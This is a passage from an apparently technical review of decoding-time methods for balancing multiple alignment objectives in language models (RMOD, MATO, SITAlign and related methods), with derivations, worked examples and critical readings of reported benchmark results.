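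The max-min distribution gives every user an expected weighted reward of 0.67, whatever their true weights. Using equal weights instead gives between 0.38 and 1.24, depending on the user, and more than 0.67 for every user who would put more than a third of the weight on the first objective. The max-min distribution is therefore worth using only for someone who knows very little about the weights or would find a bad result on one objective unacceptable.

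### From the exact solution to the algorithm

No program can list every possible block of 16 tokens, so the practical algorithm works with a sample. For each block it does the following:

- The base model writes K candidate blocks.
- A value function estimates the final reward of each candidate for every objective.
- Starting from equal weights, the program takes a set number of steps towards the weights that minimise Z, with the average over the K candidates standing in for the sum over all blocks.
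- It appends the candidate with the highest weighted value to the response.

The value function is a single small model with one output per objective. Son and his co-authors built it from a GPT-2 reward model and trained it to predict the final rewards of complete answers written by the base model. It therefore undervalues openings that lead to high rewards only if steering continues, as MAVIS's value functions do after their first training round.

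In theory, the expected rewards are equal because the block is drawn at random from the tilted distribution, but the algorithm's last step always takes the top-scoring block. In the example, the weighted values are about 0.20 for A and 0.90 for B, so the algorithm picks B. The first objective then gets a reward of 0 and the second gets 1, which makes the lowest reward worse than under the base model.

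Sampling the candidates brings back some randomness, but not enough. With 16 candidates and exact weights for each sample, the algorithm chooses A when between one and five of the candidates are A, or when all of them are. This happens about 11% of the time, so the expected rewards are 0.21 and 0.89. If the algorithm instead drew one of the 16 candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their weighted values divided by β, the expected rewards would be about 0.71 and 0.64. Son and colleagues justify their shortcut on the grounds that computing the full distribution takes a lot of computation, but a random draw among the existing candidates would need no further calls to either model.

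Taking the maximum also makes the choice fragile. In the example, the choice switches from A to B when the sample contains six copies of A instead of five. *Swiss-Knife* (2026), which proposes a different decoder, includes a theorem that selecting the top-scoring option has unbounded sensitivity to errors in the rewards. A rule that aggregates pairwise comparisons keeps the effect of an error at most proportional to its size.

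RMOD partly remedies this by recomputing the weights before every block. If B leaves the first objective far behind, the value function should predict a low value for that objective, and the next weights will favour blocks that help it, so the objectives can become balanced over several blocks. In one response that Son and his co-authors traced, most of the weight was on truthfulness for the first two blocks, and safety received weight in the last two, after its predicted value had stayed low. But a short answer may end before the balance is corrected, and the theorem about equal rewards does not cover balancing over several blocks.

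### Results on three datasets

All the experiments used gemma-2-2b-it, an open chat model with about 2 billion parameters. The most informative comparison is with uniform decoding, which uses the same algorithm and value function but keeps the weights equal, so any difference in results comes from the weights.

Anthropic's HH dataset tests helpfulness against harmlessness. Some of its prompts ask for ordinary advice, such as a workout routine, and others ask for insults or private information. With 16 candidates per block and 16 tokens per block, RMOD had a worst-case reward of 1.27, compared with 1.12 for uniform decoding. A separate evaluation used GPT-4o as a judge. An answer won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower of the two scores for the base model's answer.

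| Method | Worst-case reward | Worst-case win rate (GPT-4o) | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Model trained on RMOD's answers | 1.00 | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| Uniform decoding | 1.12 | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on both rewards | 0.78 | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| Direct preference optimisation on both rewards | 0.39 | 52.8% | 0.32 |

The lead over uniform decoding is clear when the reward models score the answers, but only 1.5 percentage points when GPT-4o does. With 1,024 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Other results from the same judge also weaken the case for targeting the worst reward. Son and colleagues had the base model write 16 complete answers to each prompt and used the reward models to pick one. Picking by helpfulness alone gave a worst-case win rate of 58.5%, while picking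 by worst-case reward gave 52.6%, down from 54.2% with eight answers. They attribute the decline to over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward model, meaning that its scores continued to guide the choice after they stopped matching GPT-4o's judgments of harmlessness.

MOD and parameter averaging both had a lower worst-case reward than uniform decoding at every weighting tested, from all weight on one objective to all weight on the other.

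One prompt asked the model to name the ugliest part of its body. Under uniform decoding, the model answered that it had no body and that beauty was subjective, which scored 1.88 for harmlessness but −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD's answer added reasons why beauty standards can do harm and suggested where to find support. It scored 1.41 for harmlessness and 1.15 for helpfulness. RMOD gave up some harmlessness because its changing weights favored helpfulness, the worst-served objective. A developer who wants to protect safety above all can rely on max-min to do so only while safety has the lowest reward.

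UltraFeedback, the second dataset, contains general requests, from programming to explaining an analogy. The researchers used five rewards: safety, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They normalised each reward so that differences in scale would not affect the result. Uniform decoding improved the other rewards but reduced safety, whereas RMOD raised safety, the worst-case reward, and reduced the others only slightly.

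With safety removed from the list, the four remaining objectives were mostly aligned, and RMOD had a higher average reward than uniform decoding on all four. This result is hard to explain with RMOD's theory. Uniform decoding picks the candidate with the highest average predicted value, so if the predictions were accurate and there were only one choice to make, no other rule could beat it on every objective. RMOD's advantage must come from errors in the value function, from the way early choices affect later ones, or from chance.

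On ValuePrism, the third dataset, the model wrote one-sentence comments on everyday situations. The objectives were up to ten values, rights and duties, including autonomy, the right to life, justice and compassion. A separate model estimated how likely each comment was to support each of them. RMOD kept a higher worst-case reward than uniform decoding as objectives were added, though the reward fell for both. Some decline is expected, since adding an objective can never raise the minimum for a given text. When the objectives were added in reverse order, the worst-case reward started lower and still fell, which suggests that a few of the ten were especially hard to satisfy.

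### Block size and speed

Shorter blocks let the decoder choose more often, but they also let it drift further from the base model. On HH, the win rate fell as the blocks grew from 16 to 64 and then 256 tokens. At 256 tokens, a block covers the whole answer, so the method amounts to picking the best of K complete answers. On UltraFeedback, Son and his co-authors also tried blocks of 4 and 8 tokens, but the gains peaked at 16 to 32. They suggest that the value function distinguishes poorly between very short blocks because a few tokens change the expected reward only slightly. RMOD beat all the baselines at each of the five block sizes except 8.

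Luo and colleagues object that solving a max-min problem at every decoding step takes a lot of computation, because it usually has to be solved iteratively. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, 4.5% more than the 3.14 seconds the same method took with fixed weights. This overhead is small because RMOD solves the problem only once per block, and adjusting a handful of numbers takes far less time than running a language model. A method that updates its weights at every token would have to solve the problem 16 times as often.

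RMOD is about ten times slower than the plain model, which takes 0.32 seconds, mainly because it writes 16 candidates for every block and discards 15 of them. To reduce this time, Son and colleagues had RMOD answer 16,000 prompts and trained the model on the answers. The trained model runs at normal speed and keeps part of the gain, but its behaviour is fixed again, so a new set of objectives would require new training.

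### What 1/β changes in practice

Son and his co-authors varied 1/β from 0.1 to 10 on HH. At low values, the weights stayed nearly equal and RMOD behaved like uniform decoding, but at high values the weights concentrated on harmlessness, the worst-served objective. The researchers present 1/β as a single parameter that can cover a broad range of behaviour.

The exact solution behaves differently. In the two-block example, the optimal weight on the first objective is 1/3 − β(ln 2)/3, or zero if that is negative. At 1/β = 0.1, all the weight should go to the second objective, and at 1/β = 10 the weights should be 0.31 and 0.69. When the penalty for leaving the base model is high, the distribution stays close to the base model whatever the weights are. The worst-served objective is then the one that the base model serves worst, so it gets all the weight.

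A likely explanation is that the program takes only a limited number of steps from equal weights. At each step it updates

w_k ← w_k · exp( −η · (w_k/β) · Σ p(z) · exp( Σ w_j · V_j(z) / β ) · V_k(z) )

and rescales the weights to sum to 1, where η is the step size. The change in the exponent grows with 1/β. With η = 1, the first step in the example moves the weights from 0.50 and 0.50 to only 0.49 and 0.51 at 1/β = 0.1. At 1/β = 10 it overshoots, leaving practically no weight on the first objective. Both results match the pattern in the experiment and contradict the exact solution.

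Choosing the top-scoring block reinforces this effect. Multiplying every weighted value by 1/β doesn't change their order, so β can affect the choice only through the weights. In the algorithm as tested, 1/β therefore seems to control how far the weights move from equality more than how far the text may depart from the base model.

### No input for the user's priorities

The main objection to RMOD is that it does not take a user prior into account. Users can choose which objectives to include, but they cannot specify that accuracy matters more than humour. Suppose a user in the two-block example wants weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A fixed-weight decoder would give A a probability of 0.85 and achieve a weighted reward of 1.54. The max-min distribution achieves a weighted reward of only 0.67, less than the unsteered base model's 0.95.

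Son and colleagues can answer that RMOD is not meant for this person. They describe it as improving the balance between rewards "without any information about the weights for the objectives". A company that releases one assistant to the public may have several standards to meet and no defensible way to rank them. Without RMOD, it would realistically have to guess the weights, usually by making them equal, and the UltraFeedback results show that equal weights can sacrifice safety even when nobody has chosen to do so.

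This reply does not cover every case. Someone who says that safety must never suffer has already stated a priority, yet RMOD would still trade safety for humour whenever humour had the lower reward. Many users also know something about their weights, even if they could not give exact numbers. Starting the search from the user prior instead of from equal weights would not solve the problem, because the function is convex and a completed search normally reaches the same weights from any positive starting point. The prior has to be part of the optimisation problem to affect the result, as it is in MATO, which penalises moving the weights.

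## The case for weights tied to the user's choice

If a user asks for 80% helpfulness and 20% humour, a fixed-weight decoder applies those weights at every token, even when the text is turning out without any humour. RMOD would correct the missing humour but would not use the requested 80% weight on helpfulness. MATO, which Luo and colleagues published in May 2026 and have since revised, treats the user's weights (the user prior) as a default. The decoder can depart from them to help a lagging objective, but it incurs a penalty for doing so.

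### The weight rule

Let R_k be the accumulated reward of objective k, meaning the sum of the surrogate rewards of all tokens in the prefix, and let u_k be its weight in the user prior. Before each token, MATO chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ w_k · R_k + τ · KL(w ‖ u)

On its own, the first term would put all the weight on the objective with the lowest accumulated reward. The second term adds a penalty equal to τ times the weights' KL divergence from the user prior. τ is the weight temperature, and it plays the same role for the weights as β does for the text.

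The solution comes from the same rearrangement that produced the tilted distribution. Define

w*_k = u_k · exp(−R_k/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ u_k · exp(−R_k/τ)

If we solve this for R_k and substitute the result, the quantity to minimise becomes τ · KL(w ‖ w*) − τ · ln Z. Z does not depend on w, and the KL term is zero only when w equals w*, so w* is the unique solution. The rule is therefore another exponential tilt, this time of the user's weights, and the minus sign shifts weight towards objectives with low rewards.

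Suppose helpfulness has accumulated a reward of 2.0 and humour 0.5.

| User prior (helpfulness / humour) | τ | Weights MATO uses | Minimum value, −τ · ln Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 0.18 / 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 10 | 0.46 / 0.54 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 1 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 1.47 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 10 | 0.77 / 0.23 | 1.68 |

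As τ grows, the weights approach the user prior, and MATO becomes a fixed-weight decoder. As τ shrinks towards zero, all the weight goes to the objective with the lowest accumulated reward. Luo and colleagues use τ = 1 in their experiments.

With two objectives, the ratio of the weights is

w_1 / w_2 = (u_1 / u_2) · exp( −(R_1 − R_2)/τ )

so only the gap between the rewards matters. A prior of 0.8 and 0.2 favours helpfulness four to one. At τ = 1, the two weights become equal once helpfulness is ahead by ln 4, or about 1.39, and beyond that point the decoder favours humour. The user prior thus determines how far ahead an objective can get before the rule turns against it. An objective with a prior weight of zero keeps a weight of zero whatever its reward.

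The formula is simple because the rewards of the prefix are already known when MATO sets the weights. Adding the same penalty to RMOD's problem would mean minimising β · ln Z(w) + τ · KL(w ‖ u), where Z(w) is the sum over possible next blocks from the previous section. The weights appear inside the exponentials of that sum, so there is generally no closed form. In MATO, the next token cannot change the rewards of a prefix that is already written, so the minimax theorem, which makes RMOD's weights and text an equilibrium, does not carry over. Luo and colleagues nevertheless present MATO's rule as a regularised version of the max-min game.

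### A soft minimum

The minimum value −τ · ln Z lies between the lowest accumulated reward and the average reward under the user prior. Choosing w = u makes the penalty zero and gives exactly that average, so the minimum cannot be higher. It also cannot be lower than the lowest reward, because a weighted average of the rewards never is and the penalty is never negative. For the prior of 0.8 and 0.2, the table shows the value rising from near the lower bound of 0.5 to near the upper bound of 1.7 as τ grows. Functions of this kind are called soft minimums.

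The soft minimum offers some protection to users who stated their weights imprecisely. Because it is the smallest value over all weights, any other weights v satisfy

Σ v_k · R_k ≥ −τ · ln Z − τ · KL(v ‖ u)

A user might state weights of 0.8 and 0.2 but really prefer 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence between the two pairs of weights is 0.10, so at τ = 1 the prefix is worth at least 1.47 − 0.10 = 1.37 to this user, and its actual value is 1.40. The max-min approach guarantees every user the lowest reward, here 0.5, whatever their weights. The soft minimum gives a higher floor to users whose real weights are close to the stated ones and a lower floor to those whose weights are far from them. This is reasonable if people know their priorities only roughly.

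The soft minimum also gives MATO a justification that Luo and colleagues do not offer. Its slope with respect to R_k is w*_k, so a small increase in one accumulated reward raises the soft minimum by about that increase times the objective's current weight. Tilting the next token by the weighted reward therefore gives the largest immediate gain in the soft minimum for a given KL penalty, as long as each token's rewards are small compared with τ. With larger token rewards, the linear estimate overstates the gain because the soft minimum is concave.

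### The same formula in robust training

Accumulated rewards are sums over tokens, so MATO's weights can also be computed one token at a time. Each new token multiplies the weight of objective k by exp(−r_k/τ), where r_k is the token's reward for that objective, and the weights are then rescaled. Ramesh and colleagues adjust the weights of groups in almost the same way during training, using a group's loss in place of the negative reward.

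Distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of statistics, also leads to the formula. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) deals with models that learn from the preferences of one population and then serve another. Sahu and Wells train the model for the worst case within an ambiguity set, which contains every data distribution within a distance ε of the training data. If the KL divergence measures that distance, the worst case has a standard form that weights each example in proportion to p_i · exp(loss_i/τ), where p_i is the example's share of the training data and τ is the multiplier for the limit ε. This becomes MATO's rule when objectives replace examples, the user prior replaces the data distribution and negative rewards replace losses. Sahu and Wells accordingly use importance weighting in the KL version of their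 algorithm.

Robust training usually fixes the distance ε and lets τ adjust, whereas MATO fixes τ and lets the distance vary. With equal prior weights, a limit of ε = 0.1 would keep the weights of two objectives between about 0.28 and 0.72. MATO has no such limit, so the weight of an objective that keeps falling further behind approaches 1.

### Steering by comparing prompts

The weight rule needs a reward for each objective, and MATO computes each one by comparing the base model's predictions with and without a prompt. Several earlier methods make this comparison for a single preference. Context Steering, a personalisation method from He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), computes the log-probability of each token with and without some information about the user. It multiplies the difference by an adjustable factor and adds the result to the model's scores. *CoS*, a set of slides about the method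 by Pandey, He and colleagues, gives the example of a user who says "I am a toddler" and asks about Newton's second law. The plain model gives a textbook definition, while the steered model's answer includes giggling and calls the law a "super cool secret code".

*Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) uses the comparison to find a direction in which to change the next-token distribution. It takes one step in that direction, using a closed-form solution under a limit on the divergence. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this step relies on a linear approximation, which becomes poor when the prompt changes the model's output a lot.

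Their own method, OPAD, treats the log-ratio as a reward and tilts the prompted model by it. The reward adds the log-ratios of the current and the previous token. As the formula is written, the previous token's term is the same for every candidate and disappears in the rescaling, which leaves

π(y) ∝ p(y | c)^(1 + 1/β) / p(y)^(1/β)

where c is the prompt stating the preference. This is the product from decoding-time realignment with a factor above 1, so OPAD exaggerates whatever the prompt changed. Zhu and colleagues assume that the model already knows enough to satisfy the request but follows the prompt only partly. If the model misunderstands the preference, the same formula exaggerates the misunderstanding.

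*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) repeats the step many times for each token. It starts from the prompted distribution. Each round moves the distribution further from the unprompted one and recomputes the log-ratio, while penalties keep the distribution close to its starting point and to the previous round. Each round has a closed-form solution, so the repetition takes little time. In 64 combinations of model, dataset and preference, Amulet had the highest reward-model score in 75% and Linear Alignment in 20%. Amulet had the highest score in all 16 combinations with Llama-3.1-8B but in only 56% of those with Qwen2-7B.

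All of these methods can take several preferences at once if the prompt lists them. The log-ratio then measures the effect of the whole list, so it doesn't show whether the output neglects one of them. MATO compares prompts separately for each objective, so it can adjust the weight of each one.

### One token, step by step

With four objectives, MATO runs the model six times to produce a single token. One run has only the user's question and the prefix, four add a prompt for one objective each, and the sixth uses the anchor prompt, a fixed text that lists all objectives with the user's weights. The decoder then does the following:

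- It updates each accumulated reward with β times the log-ratio of the last token.
- It computes the weights from the user prior and the accumulated rewards.
- It multiplies the anchor distribution by the weighted product of the single-objective distributions and rescales the result.
- It refines this merged distribution in 80 rounds, using Amulet's update.
- It samples the next token from the refined distribution.

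Suppose a text has accumulated 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for humour, and its current sentence so far is "The meeting was". The user prior treats the two objectives equally, and β and τ are both 1, so the weights are 0.18 for helpfulness and 0.82 for humour. The prompted probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Base | Helpfulness prompt | Humour prompt | Anchor prompt | Merged, weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Merged, weights 0.18 / 0.82 |
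|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| unproductive | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| glacial | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

Reweighting doubles the probability of "glacial". If the decoder draws that word, humour gains ln(0.50/0.10) = 1.61 and helpfulness loses 0.69. The accumulated rewards become 2.11 for humour and 1.31 for helpfulness. The next weights are 0.31 for humour and 0.69 for helpfulness, so one strongly humorous word reverses the priorities.

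In the merged distribution, the anchor has an exponent of 1 and the single-objective distributions have exponents that sum to 1, for a total of 2, compared with 1 for the weighted product in multi-objective decoding. If every prompt gave the same distribution, merging would square it, which has the same effect as halving the sampling temperature. The anchor's share does not depend on the accumulated rewards. Luo and colleagues include the anchor to keep the text coherent, but it also dampens the effect of the changing weights.

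β cancels out of the merged distribution but not out of the weight rule, because the accumulated rewards are proportional to it. The weights therefore depend on the ratio of β to τ. The list of settings in the MATO paper gives τ = 1 but no value for β, so the strength of the reweighting in the experiments is not fully specified.

In each refinement round, a token scores positively if the current distribution gives it a higher probability than the base model does. The update favours high-scoring tokens, with separate penalties for moving away from the merged distribution and from the previous round's distribution. Luo and colleagues take the rationale from OPAD. If the merged distribution approximates the ideal one better than the base model does, moving further from the base model should bring the decoder closer to the ideal. But these rounds use no new information about what the user wants,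 so they can also amplify errors in the merged distribution.

### Looking back instead of ahead

MATO's weights depend only on the text already written, whereas RMOD's depend on a value function's predictions. The difference matters when the reward for an objective comes late. If the prefix contains the set-up of a joke, a good value function includes the likely punchline in its prediction, so the decoder doesn't add more humour. A rule based on accumulated reward may raise humour's weight just before the punchline because humour's total is still lagging.

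If properly tuned models replaced the prompts, the accumulated reward would also account for future reward, because each token's log-ratio would include the change in future value. If the only reward comes at the end of the text, these changes add up to the value of the prefix minus the value of an empty response. In the earlier joke example at β = 0.2, the set-up alone would contribute 0.82 − 0.74 = 0.08. A good punchline would then add 0.18, and a bad one would subtract 0.82. With prompts, how much of the future a surrogate reward captures depends on how the model interprets them.

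In return, MATO needs no training, and adding an objective takes only a sentence of description. Changing the weights can make a value function's estimates out of date, but not MATO's rewards, because the accumulated reward of a prefix doesn't depend on what the decoder does next.

### Results with four preferences

Luo and colleagues tested MATO on Multifaceted, a dataset of 945 queries. Each query comes with four preferences, such as "vivid imagery" or "inclusive language", one each for style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scored every response on each preference from 1 to 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the scoring. The average score covers all four preferences, while the worst score is the lowest of the four for each response, averaged over the queries. The plain prompt in the table lists all four preferences and leaves the decoding unchanged, and OPAD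 used the same list.

| Base model | Judge | Average: plain prompt | Average: OPAD | Average: MATO | Worst: plain prompt | Worst: OPAD | Worst: MATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-4o | 2.78 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 1.64 | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 4.19 | 4.28 | 4.30 | 3.23 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPT-4o | 3.07 | 2.99 | 3.23 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | 3.97 | 4.03 | 4.08 | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.22 |
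| Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o | 4.24 | 4.57 | 4.63 | 3.92 | 4.02 | 4.12 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Claude | 2.41 | 2.52 | 2.55 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude | 3.61 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 2.47 | 2.57 | 2.61 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Claude | 2.62 | 2.59 | 2.64 | 1.62 | 1.67 | 1.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claude | 3.39 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.32 | 2.33 | 2.40 |

MATO has the highest worst score in every row, as a rule that helps lagging objectives should, but most of its margins are small. On Qwen3-8B, its average is 0.02 above OPAD's when GPT-4o is the judge and level with it when Claude is. Its largest lead, on Llama-3.2-1B, shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05 for the average and from 0.37 to 0.05 for the worst score when Claude is the judge. The paper's statement that MATO beats all baselines on all measures under the second judge is slightly too strong, because MATO ties with OPAD on the Qwen3-8B average and with the plain prompt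 on Llama-3.1-8B, where 42% of responses score at least 3 on every preference.

The paper reports no error bars because, according to its checklist, the random seed was fixed and the results are deterministic. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but it does not show how much the scores would change with another seed or another set of queries. That uncertainty can be roughly estimated for the share of responses that satisfy all four preferences. On Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge, MATO reaches 75% and OPAD 74%, and with 945 queries each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B the figures are 73% and 68%, a lead of more than twice its standard error if the two samples are treated as independent. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single margin, although the queries are the same throughout.

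With the plain prompt, Qwen3-32B's average score is only 0.05 higher than Qwen3-8B's, so the sum of its four scores is 0.20 higher. But its worst score is 0.69 higher, so the other three must be lower by a total of 0.49, which is possible but surprising for the larger model.

In this test, Amulet had all four preferences in one prompt, and GPT-4o gave it a lower average score than the unsteered base model in three of four cases, for example 2.06 against 2.78 on Llama-3.2-1B. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between several objectives and a single direction of optimisation. The strength of the steering may also have contributed, since Zhang and colleagues recommend a factor of 2 for the log-ratio, whereas MATO uses 0.5 when it applies the same update.

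A separate check supports MATO more clearly. GPT-4o scored how well the answers served the original request, ignoring the four preferences. OPAD scored below the unsteered base model in all four cases. The gap was largest on Llama-3.1-8B, where OPAD scored 3.58, the base model 4.08 and MATO 4.11. MATO was no more than 0.02 below the base model in any case. OPAD's preference scores thus came with some loss of answer quality, which MATO avoided.

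The judges can give high scores to flawed answers, however. One query asked for a sentence containing the words bench, kid, line, ride and sit. MATO's answer began with "The bench kid line ride sit", followed by a dash and a description of children sharing a public space. It received scores of 4, 5, 3 and 4, although it never combined the five words into a grammatical sentence. OPAD's answer began the same way and received 2, 1, 1 and 3.

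Every query in the main test weighted its four preferences equally, so the test cannot show the benefit of respecting an unequal user prior. The test also leaves out RMOD and multi-objective decoding, which need trained models or value functions that nobody has for 107 preferences. In a separate experiment that varied the weights of helpfulness and humour, Luo and colleagues report that their method achieved a better Pareto front than the other training-free methods.

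### What the reweighting adds

The most direct comparison between fixed and moving weights is an ablation in which Luo and his co-authors removed parts of MATO and repeated the test on Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the models.

| Version | Average score | Worst score | All four preferences at 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MATO | 2.99 | 1.87 | 27% |
| Fixed weights, with refinement | 2.88 | 1.80 | 26% |
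| Moving weights, no refinement | 2.83 | 1.83 | 24% |
| Fixed weights, no refinement | 2.73 | 1.62 | 21% |

Moving the weights raises the average by about 0.1 with or without refinement. It raises the worst score by 0.21 without refinement but only 0.07 with it. Refinement with fixed weights also raises the worst score, by 0.18, so the gains from the two parts largely overlap on that measure. A designer who already uses refinement has less to gain from moving the weights than the MATO paper's emphasis on balance would suggest.

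The simplest version, with fixed weights and no refinement, scores slightly below the plain prompt, which had an average of 2.78 and a worst score of 1.64 in the main test. Splitting the preferences into separate prompts and multiplying the results therefore doesn't improve scores by itself. With refinement but fixed weights, MATO matches OPAD's worst score of 1.80 but has a lower average, so its lead over OPAD on this model depends on the reweighting.

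These comparisons assume that the two tests used the same queries, which is unclear. Luo and colleagues say they ran the ablation on a subset of the dataset, yet its results for full MATO are identical to those for all 945 queries. They report no ablation for the larger models, which follow prompts better and may neglect fewer preferences in the first place.

### More objectives and more time

The benefit is larger when the user has many preferences. Luo and colleagues varied the number from two to ten and measured the time per token.

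| Objectives | Average: plain prompt | Average: OPAD | Average: MATO | Seconds per token: plain prompt | Seconds per token: OPAD | Seconds per token: MATO, sequential | Seconds per token: MATO, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.28 | 4.30 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 3.51 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
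| 8 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.36 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 3.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

MATO and OPAD score equally with two objectives, but MATO scores 0.23 higher with six. A model that reads a list of ten preferences can easily overlook some of them, while MATO gives each preference its own prompt. Every method's scores still fall as objectives are added, and with ten, MATO's average is barely above the middle of the scale. Luo and colleagues suggest that the plain prompt may be preferable for two to four objectives when speed matters.

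With four objectives, a 300-token answer takes 18 seconds with the plain prompt, 72 seconds with MATO if the model runs the prompts one after another, and 36 seconds if it runs them in parallel. The hardware still processes all six prompts when they run in parallel. The paper's main efficiency comparison gives 0.16 seconds per token, which matches the sequential figure for two objectives but is too low for the four-preference test run sequentially.

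Training-based methods take longer to prepare but less time per token. In the same comparison, reinforcement learning on combined rewards took 144 hours of training and then 0.05 seconds per token. Assuming similar hardware, MATO's extra 0.11 seconds per token would add up to 144 hours after about 4.7 million tokens, or some 16,000 answers of 300 tokens. Rewards-in-Context, which trains one model to read the weights from its prompt, took 3.4 hours of training, and MATO's extra time would exceed that after fewer than 400 such answers. Training a model would therefore save computation for a service with a few stable objectives and many users, while MATO suits preferences that change often or that only a few people share.

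MATO also needs the model's full next-token probabilities, because the decoder multiplies distributions over the whole vocabulary and then samples from the result. This is straightforward with an open model running on the user's own hardware. Some interfaces return only finished text or the probabilities of a few top tokens, so their users could have MATO only if the provider built it in.

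## The case for thresholds or weights set in advance

Some researchers do not want a decoder to shift weight towards whichever objective is behind. One group argues that certain objectives are limits, so users should set minimum levels for them instead of weights. Another group uses weights but sets them before generation starts. Some of its methods predict the weights from the prompt, while others train one model to follow any weights it is given.

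### Objectives as limits

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, separates objectives that a system may trade against each other from constraints that should stay non-negotiable. It also argues that control has to move from training to the time of use. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) similarly distinguishes trade-offs from vetoes. Where safety or legality can override helpfulness, it recommends enforcing the constraint first and measuring whether it holds under pressure, rather than measuring average helpfulness.

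Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, turn this idea into a decoder called SITAlign. They take their principle from Herbert Simon, who argued in 1956 that people often "satisfice": they pursue their main goal and accept anything good enough on the rest. With V_k(y) again the expected final reward for objective k, and c_k its threshold, SITAlign looks for the distribution π that maximises

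Σ π(y) · V_1(y) − β · KL(π ‖ p), subject to Σ π(y) · V_k(y) ≥ c_k for every other objective k

Each threshold gets a multiplier λ_k ≥ 0, which is the price of falling short of it. For given multipliers, the best distribution is again a tilted one:

π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp( (V_1(y) + Σ λ_k · V_k(y)) / β )

The correct multipliers minimise β · ln Z(λ) − Σ λ_k · c_k, where Z(λ) is the rescaling sum. The slope of this function with respect to λ_k is objective k's expected reward minus its threshold. A multiplier therefore has to rise while its objective's expected reward is below the threshold, and it is zero if the objective clears the threshold without it.

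In the two-block example used for RMOD, block A has rewards of 2 and 0 on the two objectives, block B has rewards of 0 and 1, and β is 1. Tilting by the first objective alone gives B a probability of 0.12, so the second objective's expected reward is also 0.12. This already meets a threshold of 0.1 without a multiplier. Meeting a threshold of 0.4 takes a multiplier of 1.59, which raises B's probability to 0.40 and leaves the first objective with an expected reward of 1.20.

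A fixed-weight decoder with weights of 0.39 and 0.61 and a β of 0.39 would produce the same distribution. So for a single choice, weights can reach any outcome that thresholds can. With thresholds, though, the user states a level, and the decoder works out the weights needed to reach it in each context.

### SITAlign's algorithm and guarantees

For every token, SITAlign goes through four steps:

- It takes 10 candidate tokens from a model already tuned for the main objective.
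- It estimates the final reward of each candidate for each objective by sampling completions and scoring them.
- It computes the multipliers with an approximate formula.
- It tilts the candidates' probabilities and draws the next token.

The formula is there for speed, because Chehade and his co-authors consider an iterative search too expensive during decoding. They approximate Z by a quadratic function around the point where all multipliers are zero, including the main objective's, which should be 1. With one threshold and β = 1, and with the two rewards never occurring together, as in the example, this gives

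λ = (c − average of V) / (average of V²), or zero if that is negative

where the averages are over the starting model's choices. At a threshold of 0.4, the formula gives zero, because the base model's average of 0.5 clears the threshold. Pursuing the first objective then pushes the second down to 0.12. Approximating ln Z with the main objective's multiplier kept at 1 would give 2.67 and a probability of 0.66 for B, which overshoots but respects the limit. The error should be smaller in the experiments, where the starting model had already been tuned for the main objective. An exact search might also be affordable, since sampling completions for 10 candidates probably takes far longer than adjusting a few multipliers.

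Two theorems bound the shortfall in the Lagrangian, which is the main objective plus the constraints, each weighted by its multiplier. With the correct multipliers, the shortfall is at most α · KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_0) − β · h, where ρ* and ρ_0 are the optimal and original distributions over whole responses, α is the weight on the KL penalty used to tune the models that write the completions, and h is the decoder's divergence from its starting model, summed over tokens. Approximating the multipliers adds at most Λ · (β · L + c_max), where Λ is the largest size the multipliers can have, L is a smoothness constant and c_max is the highest threshold. The proof allows the estimated multipliers to be wrong by as much as Λ, so the bound doesn't tighten as the approximation improves. Λ is finite only if some distribution exceeds every threshold. Neither theorem limits how far an objective can fall below its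 threshold.

### Results for SITAlign

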